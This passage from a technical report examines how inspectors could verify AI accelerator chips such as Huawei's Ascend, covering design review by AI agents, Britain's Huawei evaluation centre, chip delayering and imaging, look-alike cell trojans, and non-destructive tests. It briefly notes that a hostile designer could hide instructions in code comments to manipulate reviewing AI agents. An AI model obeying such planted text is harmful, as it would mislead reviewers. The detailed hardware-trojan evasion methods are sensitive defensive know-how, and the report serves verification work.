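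These results make AI agents a cheap addition to a review, but a clean report from them would be weak evidence that a design has no flaws. Even the better model missed half the known flaws, and neither model's final list included any of the seven that involved missing hardening, such as failing to wipe a secret after use. In five runs on the same firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents reported 25 distinct issues, 16 of them in only one run. The agents test RTL one module at a time, so they can't confirm a bypass that involves the whole chip. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code under review contains nothing meant to manipulate the agents, such as instructions hidden in comments, but a hostile designer might include some. Reviewers could strip out the comments, though the agents would lose useful context.

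Human experts had trouble agreeing too. On 56 findings that more than one Caliptra maintainer labelled, they agreed 51% of the time, which is no better than chance by the statistical measure MacDonald and colleagues used. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own, and another to whether a required protection was missing. Reviewers from rival governments would have stronger reasons to disagree, so they would need to settle in advance what counts as a flaw.

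### Open designs for the block

The two states could avoid some of these disputes by using a security block whose design anyone can read. OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a separate security chip, which ships in Chromebooks. Caliptra is a block that chip companies build into data-centre processors, so it is closer to the running example. Caliptra verifies signed firmware at start-up, derives keys from a device secret and measurements of the firmware, and signs those measurements for a remote party. Engineers would have to add the workload log and its counter to it.

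With an open design, both states could examine the same RTL and prove the same properties with their own tools, without revealing trade secrets. Baker and colleagues want something similar, a set of heavily vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing. They write that these designs still need to be developed and built into leading AI chips.

These open designs still have flaws. The 34 Caliptra flaws come from the 295 changes that its maintainers merged between a firmware release in March 2026 and late October. In another case, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller was authorized to issue them, which could have let an attacker read or write arbitrary memory. Maintainers can patch firmware, but the two states would have to review each patch together or freeze the design and accept its known flaws.

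The open projects' threat models also generally assume that the chip's maker is honest, which an inspector can't do here. They cover malicious inputs and physical attacks instead. OpenTitan's start-up code checks the next stage of firmware against the public keys of the "Silicon Creator", the party that makes the chip. If Huawei built the block into an Ascend chip under the same arrangement, Huawei would have the authority to sign that firmware, so the two states would have to agree on who holds the keys.

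Publishing a block's design also doesn't solve the decoy problem. Caliptra responds to commands from the rest of the chip, and the company that integrates it decides whether the computing cores can run without it.

### Rerunning the design tools

Reviewers could try to avoid some of the comparisons by rerunning the design software on the reviewed RTL and checking whether it reproduces the layout. An exact match would be strong evidence that nobody had altered the design in between, but it would not rule out a compromised tool, which could insert the same backdoor both times.

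The computing cost alone need not be prohibitive. If the software kept 50,000 processor cores busy for 30 days, it would use 36 million core-hours, which would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed three cents per core-hour. Getting the licences and information is likely to be harder. Besides the right software version and settings, reviewers would need the factory's files, the designer's scripts, and every correction engineers made by hand in the last weeks before production.

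Even then the files might not match. No software can find the best arrangement of millions of cells, so the tools search for a good one. They divide the search among many processors, and the order in which these finish can change later choices. Some tools also use random numbers or stop at a time limit. Two runs can therefore produce different layouts that are both correct, so a mismatch is not evidence of cheating.

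A designer could plan for repeatable runs from the start by fixing the random numbers, recording every setting and accepting slower software. This is more practical for a small security block than for a whole accelerator. For the rest of the chip, equivalence checking is better because it accepts any correct result.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has tried reviewing Huawei's products from the inside, though it was checking software in telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement between the company and the government. Huawei owned it, but the staff needed the clearance Britain requires for regular access to highly classified material. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the programme of work. From 2014 an Oversight Board, with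 the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported to the government each year. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) examined source code and tested equipment, completing 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 39 in 2018. Its oversight board's first three reports concluded that any risks to national security had been mitigated, according to The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*. The fourth, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), offered "only limited assurance".

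Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code in its repositories. Huawei delivered all the code again by December 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one. Huawei also could not reliably build the same product twice from the same source, so the centre couldn't show that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei and the centre picked four products to work on, and after significant effort they could rebuild one of them repeatably.

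A year later, no British operator had been able to install that one product, because it depended on versions of other software that the operators didn't have. The centre was still checking the other three. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the centre's staff had traced the trouble to basic disorder in how Huawei built its software. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some compilers, the tools that turn source code into running software, gave different results from the same input. Components with identical version numbers differed significantly. Huawei had rejected a 2016 report from the centre that described many of these faults. The centre and the NCSC now agreed that redesigning the whole process would be better than continuing product by product.

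The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. An honest company can therefore fail such a review through poor record-keeping, and inspectors under a chip agreement may be unable to tell this from concealment. The board also pointed out that linking source code to a product does not show that the code is secure. In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators.

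The centre eventually verified eight product builds by the end of 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, but the board called the work "a bespoke project" because Huawei's normal process still didn't produce matching builds. The centre also had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because the four operators were using different ones. A chip would be easier in this respect because its circuit can't change after manufacture, although its firmware can.

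Hardware then became a problem as well. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to listed companies, and Huawei began to replace American components in its products. The centre expected to need more people and skill to analyse the redesigned hardware with the same confidence. After the United States tightened its rules in 2020, the NCSC feared it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products and advised operators to stop buying them, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. An inspecting side would have much less leverage over Ascend chips that China makes for its own use, since it could not threaten to stop buying them.

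In 2020 Huawei supplied another eight builds that the centre could easily link to their source code, and promised to do the same for all the network equipment it sold to British operators from December of that year. Six of the centre's nine requests for hardware arrived late, though the board found no harm to the centre's work. A contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine, a freedom the board insisted was vital. Chip inspectors would need the same freedom written into the agreement.

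The public can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise. The government has published no report on the centre since 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since closed the oversight committee and replaced it with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

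## Comparing the finished chip with its design

For years, Britain's reviewers could not show that the source code they had read was the code running in the equipment. Chip inspectors likewise need to show that a finished chip matches the design they reviewed, and they can do so by taking the chip apart and photographing its circuits. They can then compare the images with the layout the inspected state disclosed, or rebuild the netlist from the images without using the layout. Comparison is easier because the inspectors know what each spot should look like. Both methods destroy every chip examined, whereas X-ray and infrared imaging would leave the chips intact.

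### Taking the chip apart

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering. It divides the work on a chip into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, joining the images, recognising the circuit elements and extracting the netlist.

Technicians first remove the package, dissolving ordinary plastic in acid and milling off the metal lid that covers some multi-die packages. They then often cut through one die to learn the material and thickness of each layer. They remove the layers of another die from the top down by polishing it, etching it with chemicals or bombarding it with ions, and they image each layer as it appears.

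Removing a layer to the same depth everywhere is difficult, and going too far destroys the next layer before anyone has imaged it. For a layer 30 nanometres thick on a die 20 millimetres across, technicians have to keep the surface level to about one part in 670,000, which is like levelling a kilometre of road to within 1.5 millimetres.

The SEM sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the exposed surface and measures the electrons that come back. Each point gives one pixel. Electrons that bounce back make metal look bright against the dark insulation. Lower-energy electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface show fine relief, so they suit imaging transistor gates. Operators also choose the beam's voltage and how long it rests on each point. Karadağ and colleagues note that the best settings differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip.

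Technicians can also image the chip from the back. The transistors are under all the wiring, so thinning the silicon from underneath exposes the standard cells without removing the metal layers. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) explains that the remaining silicon must be as even as possible, because SEM images are very sensitive to the thickness of the surface material. A back-side image shows which cells the chip contains and where they are, but not how the upper wires connect them, so on its own it can't reveal an added or missing wire.

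### From images to a circuit

An SEM captures only a small area of the chip at a time, so operators take overlapping images. Software joins these into a picture of the whole layer by matching the overlaps. The software then lines up each layer with the one below, so that the vias, the vertical connections between layers, meet the right wires.

Recognition software then finds the wires, vias and cells. It can identify a cell by comparing it with a library of reference images. If there is no library, analysts can build one by looking for repeated patterns. The software rebuilds the netlist by working out each cell's function and tracing the wires between cells.

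Each stage can introduce errors. Dust hides parts of the circuit, uneven etching leaves residue or removes part of a layer, and electric charge on the surface distorts the image. Thin wires that run close together can look joined. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several copies of a chip and that people will always have to correct some of the software's output.

In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur in recognising wires. They adapted an image-recognition model from Meta to SEM images of 14 chips, with structures from about 200 down to 20 nanometres. They counted only mistakes that would change the recovered circuit: a break in a wire, a false join between two wires, a missed wire or an invented one. Trained on all 14 chips and tested on other images of them, the model made 0.62 errors per 100 wires. When trained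 on only seven of the chips, it made 5.53 errors per 100 wires on the other seven, compared with 22.25 for the best earlier method they could reproduce.

An inspector opening a new Ascend model for the first time would be closer to the second case. In a security block with a million wire segments, an error rate of 5.53% would produce about 55,000 errors, and 0.62% would still produce 6,200. If the inspector has a layout, most errors appear as mismatches, and an analyst can recheck each one. Without a layout, an error passes unnoticed into the rebuilt netlist, where it may look like a design fault or hide a real one.

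Imaging a second copy of the chip removes many of the errors. If errors affected a random 0.62% of wires in each copy, only about 38 wires per million would have errors in both. A second copy helps with errors caused by dust, which lands in different places on each chip, but not with closely spaced wires that the software misreads on every copy.

### How long the imaging takes

The number of pixels in one layer is the area of the die divided by the area of a pixel. The closest wires on SMIC's N+3 process are about 16 nanometres wide, so a 5-nanometre pixel gives roughly three pixels across a wire. Each pixel then covers 25 square nanometres. A 650-square-millimetre die, about the size of the compute die in the Ascend 910C, has

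650 × 10¹² nm² ÷ 25 nm² = 2.6 × 10¹³ pixels,

or 26 trillion pixels per layer. If one beam records 10 million pixels a second, that takes 2.6 million seconds, about 30 days. A 5-square-millimetre security block has 200 billion pixels per layer and takes about five and a half hours.

The assumed imaging speed matters a great deal, and published experience suggests it is optimistic. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 experiment on finding altered cells, Puschner, Moos and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image one layer of 0.962 square millimetres on a 28-nanometre chip. The assumed beam would cover 0.9 square millimetres an hour, about 34 times as fast.

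| Area to image | Pixels per layer | Time per layer at the assumed speed | Time per layer at the speed of the 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security block, 5 mm² | 0.2 trillion | 5.6 hours | 8 days |
| Ascend 950 compute die, about 400 mm² | 16 trillion | 18.5 days | 1.7 years |
| 650 mm² die | 26 trillion | 30 days | 2.8 years |

A full comparison also requires imaging every layer. If a chip has 30 layers of transistors, wires and vias, one beam at the assumed speed would take about two and a half years to image the 650-square-millimetre die and about a week for the security block. At one byte per pixel, the images of the whole die would take up about 780 terabytes, whereas Gehrmann and colleagues put the usual volume from such an inspection at hundreds of gigabytes.

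Halving the width of a pixel would quadruple these times. The upper layers of a chip have much wider wires than the lower ones, though, so inspectors could image them with 20-nanometre pixels in a sixteenth of the time. These figures exclude sample preparation. Gehrmann and colleagues estimate that preparing and imaging a sample can take weeks to months.

### Running it in parallel, or imaging less

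Baker and colleagues propose three ways to speed up the work, which inspectors could combine:

- **Across layers.** A laboratory takes one copy of the chip for each layer, removes material down to a different layer in each, and images all the copies at once.
- **Across samples.** It images the same layer of several chips at the same time, since inspectors need several chips anyway to remove noise.
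- **Within a layer.** It uses a microscope with many beams, or perhaps cuts each chip into slices and images the slices separately.

Imaging the 650-square-millimetre die would take 30 days with 30 copies and 30 microscopes, instead of two and a half years. A hundred beams in each microscope would cut that to about seven hours. Baker and colleagues cite mask-writing machines with 260,000 beams as evidence that many beams can work together. However, those machines draw patterns, while an imaging instrument also has to collect the electrons that return from each beam without mixing them up.

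Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all this needs more equipment and destroys more chips. Taking each layer from a different copy makes little difference to a comparison with the layout, since the software can check each layer against its own drawing. But if the copies differ, a netlist rebuilt from 30 of them may not match any real chip.

They also propose imaging only certain components, such as the security module. This would save far more time than adding microscopes, but the design review showed that an operator might start the computing cores by a route that bypasses the module. Inspectors would therefore also have to image the circuitry that controls the cores and the wires leading to it. If all of this covered 30 square millimetres, one beam at the assumed speed would need 33 hours per layer, or six weeks for 30 layers. A chip that sends all work through a few points would be faster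 to inspect, and its design would be easier to review.

Inspectors could make a single back-side image of the rest of the die, which would take a month at the assumed speed. The image would show whether the cells in the computing cores match the layout, so it would reveal a second control processor hidden among them. Inspectors would still need to image some metal layers to find wires that run around the block.

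### A public test with planted changes

Puschner and colleagues ran the best-known public test of whether comparing a finished chip with its design works. Moos, one of the researchers, had designed four chips during his doctorate and had them made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, so the team had both the chips and the true layouts. They couldn't alter the existing chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The comparison works the same way whichever of the two is altered.

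A researcher made ten changes at random positions in each of four chip design files. In four of the ten, the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed only filler, which designers use to occupy empty space. In the other six, the chip and the file had different cells. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells. A second group then looked for the changes without knowing where they were.

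This group thinned each chip from the back, imaged it and aligned the image with the design file. The software cut out a picture of every cell. Where the file showed filler, the software looked for vias, which filler lacks. It compared every other cell with a reference picture of another cell with the same label, and if necessary compared only the positions of the vias.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
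|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The group found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, the smallest. Dust or debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. According to the university, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers expect better results from working in a clean room with a microscope built for imaging chips.

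The number of planted changes is too small to give a reliable miss rate. All 18 replaced cells on the three larger processes were found, but the true miss rate there could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. At 28 nanometres, three of six were missed, and the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 12% to 88%.

False alarms could also take too long to check on a larger chip. At 28 nanometres the software raised about 245 per million cells. At the same rate, a security block with 50 million cells on a newer process would produce about 12,000, which would take an analyst around 200 hours at a minute each. That is manageable for one block, but not for a whole accelerator with perhaps a hundred times as many cells.

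### Cells that look alike

The test did not show whether blurred images or the cells themselves caused the three misses. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the published images to find out. Better microscopes would solve the problem if blur caused the misses, but they may not help if two cells with different functions have almost the same shape.

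They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, which appear as bright dots in the back-side images. For each type of cell, they took up to 50 examples from the chip, aligned them and kept only the vias that appeared in a majority. This removes most dust and noise, because a speck rarely lands in the same place on many cells. An analyst then checked the resulting reference pattern, and fewer than 10% needed correction. The similarity of two cell types is the number of via positions they share divided by the number that either has:

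S = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the two sets of positions. Two types that have 16 positions between them and share 12 score 0.75. A score of 1 means that their via patterns are identical.

The method checks each cell by testing whether another type fits it clearly better than the type named in the layout. A speck that adds a false via makes the cell fit every type worse, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm. Inspectors with limited time could start with the cells where the named type fits only slightly better than the next best.

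On the changes planted in 2023, the method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original method had missed. It raised 30 false alarms at 90 nanometres, 16 at 40 and 91 at 28. At 65 nanometres it raised more than 5,000, compared with six for the original method, because it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues write that their method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their counts show a reduction on only two, since the original method raised only 11 at 40 nanometres. They recommend using both methods together, because different kinds of image fault cause errors in each. On a laptop, the 28-nanometre chip took about a day of computing, plus two to four hours of an analyst's time.

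Despite the zero misses, the method might not catch a careful cheat, because the 2023 changes were random and happened to avoid the hardest cases. Dorschel and colleagues then compared every pair of cell types that have different functions but the same width, and so could replace each other. They found pairs that look identical or nearly identical in all four libraries. One pair at 90 nanometres, one at 40 and five at 28 scored exactly 1 for similarity, and the closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. When they tested the method on the closest pairs, it almost completely failed to tell the identical ones apart. One cell type in an identical pair at 28 nanometres appears 5,379 times on the chip, so these cells are not rare.

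Sharper images of the same kind wouldn't distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging the lowest metal layer from the front would tell some pairs apart but not others. The average similarity between cell types was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. The team predicts that cells will be harder to tell apart in newer processes, because tighter packing makes them more regular. But the study covered only one library from each process, so the evidence for this trend comes mainly from the 28-nanometre library.

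They also tested what such substitutions could do, using layouts of Ibex, the small open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. By exchanging a few look-alike cells, they produced a core that no longer enforced its privilege levels, so any program could reach protected memory, which in a security block could hold the signing key. They worked only with layouts and simulations.

### Keeping look-alike cells out of the design

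As a remedy, Dorschel and colleagues propose that designers avoid both cells in every look-alike pair. A dishonest factory could still print the banned cells, but they would stand out because no cell in the design would resemble them. Design software already accepts lists of cells it must not use. The researchers banned nine cell types (72 cells counting all variants) from their 28-nanometre version of Ibex and rebuilt the layout. The area grew by 0.013%, the timing worsened by 0.047% and power use rose by 0.022%.

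An agreement could require this for the security block and the circuitry that controls the cores. The two sides would attach a list of banned cells, and reviewers could check the netlist for them in minutes with an ordinary text search. This would be much easier to verify than most conditions in an agreement. The requirement would have to take effect before engineers lay out the chip, which again suggests applying it to the Ascend 970.

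Someone would first have to compile the list for SMIC's library. This requires only the positions of the vias in each cell, which SMIC might disclose more readily than complete drawings. If it refused, inspectors could measure the positions on chips they had taken apart. Dorschel and colleagues point out that either source works and one analysis covers every design that uses the library.

Nobody has published the cost of such a ban on a 7-nanometre-class process. If look-alikes are much more common there, banning them all might remove cells that designers find hard to replace. Dorschel and colleagues also want factories to draw future libraries so that any two cell types differ visibly. This would prevent look-alikes, but SMIC would have to redesign a library that other customers also use.

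The ban has a more basic limit when one government influences both the designer and the factory. Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence against a factory that can do anything, so they consider only attackers who replace one cell with another from the same library. But SMIC could draw a new cell that imitates an approved one and isn't in the library. The ban would still force a cheating state to go beyond editing a file and involve people who can design and qualify custom cells, any of whom might talk. Inspectors would need sharper images of individual transistors to rule out such a cell.

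### When the designer may be cheating too

Both studies assume that the finished design can be trusted and that the danger arises in the factory or in transport. In an Ascend inspection, the party under suspicion supplies the layout. The 37 detections out of 40 therefore measure how well inspectors would find differences between the chip and the disclosed file, not their chances of finding a backdoor that the designer included in that file.

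The reference patterns also become less reliable. Dorschel and colleagues build them by majority vote among cells on the chip itself, which works if most cells with a given label are labelled correctly. If every cell labelled as an AND gate did something else, the vote would reproduce the false pattern and no single cell would look odd. Inspectors would have to compare the patterns with the disclosed cell library and use the methods of the design review to check that each cell's transistors perform the function listed in the library. Rare cell types need separate attention, because two or three examples are too few for a majority vote.

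*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the standard procedure, in which a laboratory compares images of each layer of a chip with those of a golden chip, one known to be free of tampering. Inspectors can't follow this procedure either, because they would have a golden chip only if the two governments jointly supervised the making of one.

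The comparison is still worth doing because it checks whether the silicon matches the file that the reviewers studied. A state that wants to hide a backdoor must then either put it in the disclosed design, where reviewers may find it in the RTL or netlist, or put it only in the silicon, where the microscope may reveal it.

Rebuilding the netlist from the images would add a check that doesn't rely on the labels in the layout. For a small block, software could test whether the rebuilt netlist is equivalent to the disclosed one. For a whole accelerator, recognition errors would produce so many differences that inspectors would learn little from the check. Karadağ and colleagues also criticise much research on analysing rebuilt netlists for overly idealised assumptions. A netlist rebuilt from silicon has no names or comments, and in practice it contains mistakes that many published methods don't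 allow for.

### Changes that ordinary images don't show

Changes to a transistor's dopants, the impurities that factories add to silicon to control how it conducts, can alter how the transistor behaves without altering anything visible in an ordinary SEM image. A laboratory can reveal these changes with dopant-sensitive imaging. At suitable beam settings, regions with different dopants emit different numbers of electrons, so they appear lighter or darker even though their shapes are the same.

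The technique needs a very clean, even surface with the silicon exposed. Dorschel and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to make dopants visible, but expect uniformly good images of an entire die to be expensive and hard to obtain. They did not include it in their own tests, and recommend it as an additional check where the required assurance justifies the cost.

A security block is small enough for dopant-sensitive imaging to be practical. If this imaging ran a hundred times slower than the assumed beam, a single layer of a 5-square-millimetre block would take 23 days, compared with more than eight years for a 650-square-millimetre die. Since the dopants are in the transistor layer, inspectors would not have to image the wiring this way. They could also image only the cells that matter most, such as those that compare signatures, generate keys and advance the counter. The inspected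 side shouldn't know in advance which cells they will choose.

### Chips at 7 nanometres and newer

Most published research on reverse engineering chips covers much older processes than SMIC's. A survey by Karadağ and colleagues found that papers mainly cover processes from 180 to 28 nanometres, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers dealt with FinFETs, the raised-fin transistors used since about 22 nanometres, and none dealt with the gate-all-around transistors that followed around 2022. Another 39 papers didn't disclose the process. The survey left out technical reports and papers mainly about finding trojans.

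Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes, but this may underestimate laboratories that don't publish. The equipment costs millions of dollars and is used mainly for national security and supply-chain work. Commercial firms already examine chips of this class. SemiAnalysis, for example, measured the spacing of some wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030. But that is a much smaller task than recognising every wire on a layer, and a company that sells its findings has little reason to publish its error rates.

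An Ascend 950 would be much harder to inspect than the chips in the public benchmark. The closest wires on a typical 28-nanometre process are roughly 90 nanometres apart from centre to centre, compared with 32.5 nanometres on N+3. To keep the same number of pixels across each wire, inspectors would need almost eight times as many pixels per square millimetre. The layers are also thinner, so technicians have less room for error when they remove them.

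Even the existing results are hard to build on. Karadağ and colleagues tried the 30 sets of tools, images and other materials that researchers had published, and could reproduce the key results of only seven. Companies rarely allow researchers to publish images of their chips. Puschner and colleagues could release their images because one of them had designed the chips, using manufacturing processes old enough for a doctoral project.

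Altering the design file instead of the chip would make a test on a newer process fairly easy to arrange. TSMC made many of the older Ascend dies on a 7-nanometre-class process. If it has kept the layout, a government laboratory could ask it to plant changes in a copy, including look-alike cells, and then try to find them by comparing the copy with real dies. The test would need many more than ten changes. If the laboratory found all of 300 planted changes, it could be 95% confident of missing no more than about 1% of changes of that kind.

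## Tests that leave the chip intact

*SCARF* (2024), a paper on trojans added at the factory, points out that delayering suits only random samples. Tests that leave the chip working could cover every chip, including those already in a data centre. If a test took ten minutes, 20 test stations would need about eight weeks to check the 160,000 Ascend chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia.

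These tests reveal much less than a microscope does. They can show that a chip has an extra die or lacks a security block, but they tend to miss a small hidden circuit.

### Functional tests

In a functional test, inspectors feed the chip inputs and compare its outputs with what the specification predicts. For the logging feature, they could try to load unsigned firmware and see whether the chip rejects it. They could also run a job of known size, check that the counter goes up, and time the job to see whether the chip is faster than its data sheet claims. These tests take minutes and require only the specification, not a reference chip. They would expose a chip whose security block is missing or does nothing, as well as many honest mistakes.

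Feeding a chip test inputs can't rule out a hidden override that responds to one rare input. A 64-bit input has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all on one chip at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Inspectors could split the work across 7,000 chips and finish in a month, because chips made from the same masks respond to the same secret value. But a cheating designer can easily prevent this by requiring two secret 64-bit values in a row, which raises the time on one chip to about 10²² years.

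Test circuitry helps inspectors only a little. Many chips have scan chains, which link the storage bits so that a tester can load any values and read out the results. Inspectors could use them to set a long counter to its last value instead of waiting for it to run out. But the designer chooses which bits the chain includes, and can leave out those of a hidden circuit.

A sabotaged chip can also pass its self-test. Dubrova and colleagues' *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* analyses an attack on a random number generator that changes only the dopants of some transistors. The attacker fixes most of the generator's internal bits, so its 128-bit outputs depend on only 32 random bits. The outputs still pass the standard randomness tests. The chip's self-test compresses its results into a 32-bit checksum, so a wrong circuit has a one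 in 2³² chance of producing the right checksum. An attacker who knows the test inputs can simulate different fixed values until one produces the right checksum, which takes about two billion tries on average.

This flaw might expose a security block's signing key, because in many schemes anyone who knows the random number behind a signature can calculate the key. With 32 random bits there are only 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can try quickly.

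Dubrova and colleagues propose choosing the test inputs after the factory has finished the chip, either by writing a secret value into it or by sending new inputs each time. Inspectors could do the same by picking fresh inputs on the day of the inspection. This works for the sabotaged generator because it is always faulty. An override that waits for a signal will pass any test that doesn't include that signal.

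### Electrical fingerprints

A hidden circuit uses some power even while inactive. It also slows signals on any wire it connects to and slightly changes the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors can run the same program on many chips, measure these effects and look for chips that differ from the rest.

Suppose that a group of honest chips draws an average current μ with a standard deviation σ. A chip that draws a current x has the score

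z = (x − μ) ÷ σ.

If the inspectors flag every chip with a score above 3 or below −3, and the currents of honest chips follow a normal distribution, they will flag about 0.27% of honest chips, or about 430 false alarms among the 160,000 chips. A hidden circuit that adds a current δ shifts the score by δ ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the current among honest chips. Because no two chips have identical transistors, σ might be 5% of the average current. A hidden circuit that adds 0.01% would then shift the score by only 0.002.

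Repeating the measurement doesn't solve this. If σₚ is the real variation between chips and σₙ is the noise of the instrument, the variance after m measurements of each chip is

σₚ² + σₙ² ÷ m.

More measurements reduce the second term but not the first. Inspectors could instead compare the averages of two large groups of chips, but they would need about 4.5 million chips in each group to detect a shift of 0.002.

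Comparing several measurements from the same chip works better. A slow chip tends to be slow everywhere, while a hidden circuit slows only the paths it touches. Suppose the delays of two paths each vary by 5% between chips, but the difference between them varies by only 0.5%. If a hidden circuit slows one path by 2%, it shifts the score for that path alone by 0.4, but it shifts the score for the difference by 4, which is enough to flag the chip. For many paths, the equivalent calculation is

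D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is now the list of measurements, μ the list of their averages and Σ a table of how the measurements vary together. Inspectors need more reference chips than measurements to calculate it reliably, so 1,000 path delays require more than 1,000 reference chips unless the inspectors simplify the table.

Dubrova and colleagues wrote in 2015 that such methods typically find only trojans larger than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. At the lower limit, the smallest detectable trojan in an accelerator with five billion cells would have 500,000 cells. If inspectors could measure a security block of 50 million cells on its own, the limit would be 5,000 cells. A circuit that recognises a 128-bit number needs only a few hundred cells.

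An attacker can escape both fingerprinting and functional testing. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* that fingerprinting assumes a complex trigger with many gates, while functional testing assumes a simple one that tests will set off by chance. They point to an attack called A2, whose analogue trigger is small and hard to set off by accident, but can be activated by an ordinary program without special privileges.

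Fingerprints could still help inspectors decide which chips to examine more closely. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for microcontrollers, the small processors in everyday equipment. A neural network is trained on power measurements from untampered devices only, so it needs no examples of attacks, and it flags any device whose power use looks unusual. The paper presents the method as a middle step between quick functional tests and forensic work that takes days or weeks per device. AI accelerators are much harder to check this way, because their computing cores use so much power that they can hide the power use of a small block. The power use of untampered chips also changes as they age, so inspectors would have to compare chips with similar histories.

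### X-rays of the package

X-rays could answer the simpler question of whether the package contains only the dies that the inspected state declared. An extra die could hold a second control processor that starts the cores, or carry unlogged traffic between chips. Someone could hide it under a compute die, inside the board that carries the dies, or in a stack of memory.

A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-ray images of the package from many angles and combines them into a three-dimensional image. Silicon absorbs far fewer X-rays than solder and copper do, so a hidden die would show up mainly through its connections. Inspectors would compare the image with the package drawing and count the dies in each memory stack. Thummala and colleagues list packaging anomalies among the things X-rays can reveal.

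CT imaging of a chip's package doesn't need fine detail, because solder connections are typically tens of micrometres wide. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the resolution of commercial CT tools as 0.3 to 1 micrometre. At 10 micrometres per point, an image of a package measuring 60 by 60 by 3 millimetres has about 11 billion points, far fewer than an SEM image of one layer of a large die. Thick metal lids and heat spreaders would make the image worse, so inspectors might have to remove the cooling equipment first.

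Swapped dies are harder to find than added ones. If the factory made a second version of the Ascend 950 compute die without a working security block but with the same outline and connections, a package scan would not reveal the swap. Inspectors would have to look at the wiring inside the die.

### X-rays of the wiring

X-rays can also show individual wires, but for the finest ones researchers need a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which researchers move the chip through the beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the last, and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at every step. A computer then forms the image without a lens by working out what structure would produce all the patterns. Researchers can repeat this from many angles to build a three-dimensional image.

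The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland holds the record for resolution in X-ray imaging of chips. Its researchers reached 15 nanometres in 2017 and 4 nanometres in 2024, according to the institute's *New X-ray world record*. They had discovered that the beam was wobbling, so they took many short exposures and sorted them by the beam's position. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, January 2026), by a member of the group, still gave 4 nanometres as the result for a semiconductor device. That would be sharp enough for the most closely spaced wires on SMIC's N+3 process. But the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had cut it out of a chip with an ion beam.

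Laminography avoids cutting out such a small sample. It tilts the axis of rotation so that a flat chip can turn in the beam without blocking it edge-on. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, used this method on a 16-nanometre chip and confirmed that the connections in one area of its lowest metal layer matched the layout. They then altered a small part of the layout file, much like the planted changes in the SEM tests, and their software found the mismatch automatically. A single demonstration isn't enough to estimate a miss rate. They also note that the instrument can detect the trace elements used as dopants from the X-rays those elements give off.

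The results below differ enormously in speed. The last column assumes that researchers could cover a 5-square-millimetre security block at the same rate.

| Experiment | Resolution | Area imaged | Scan time | Time for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
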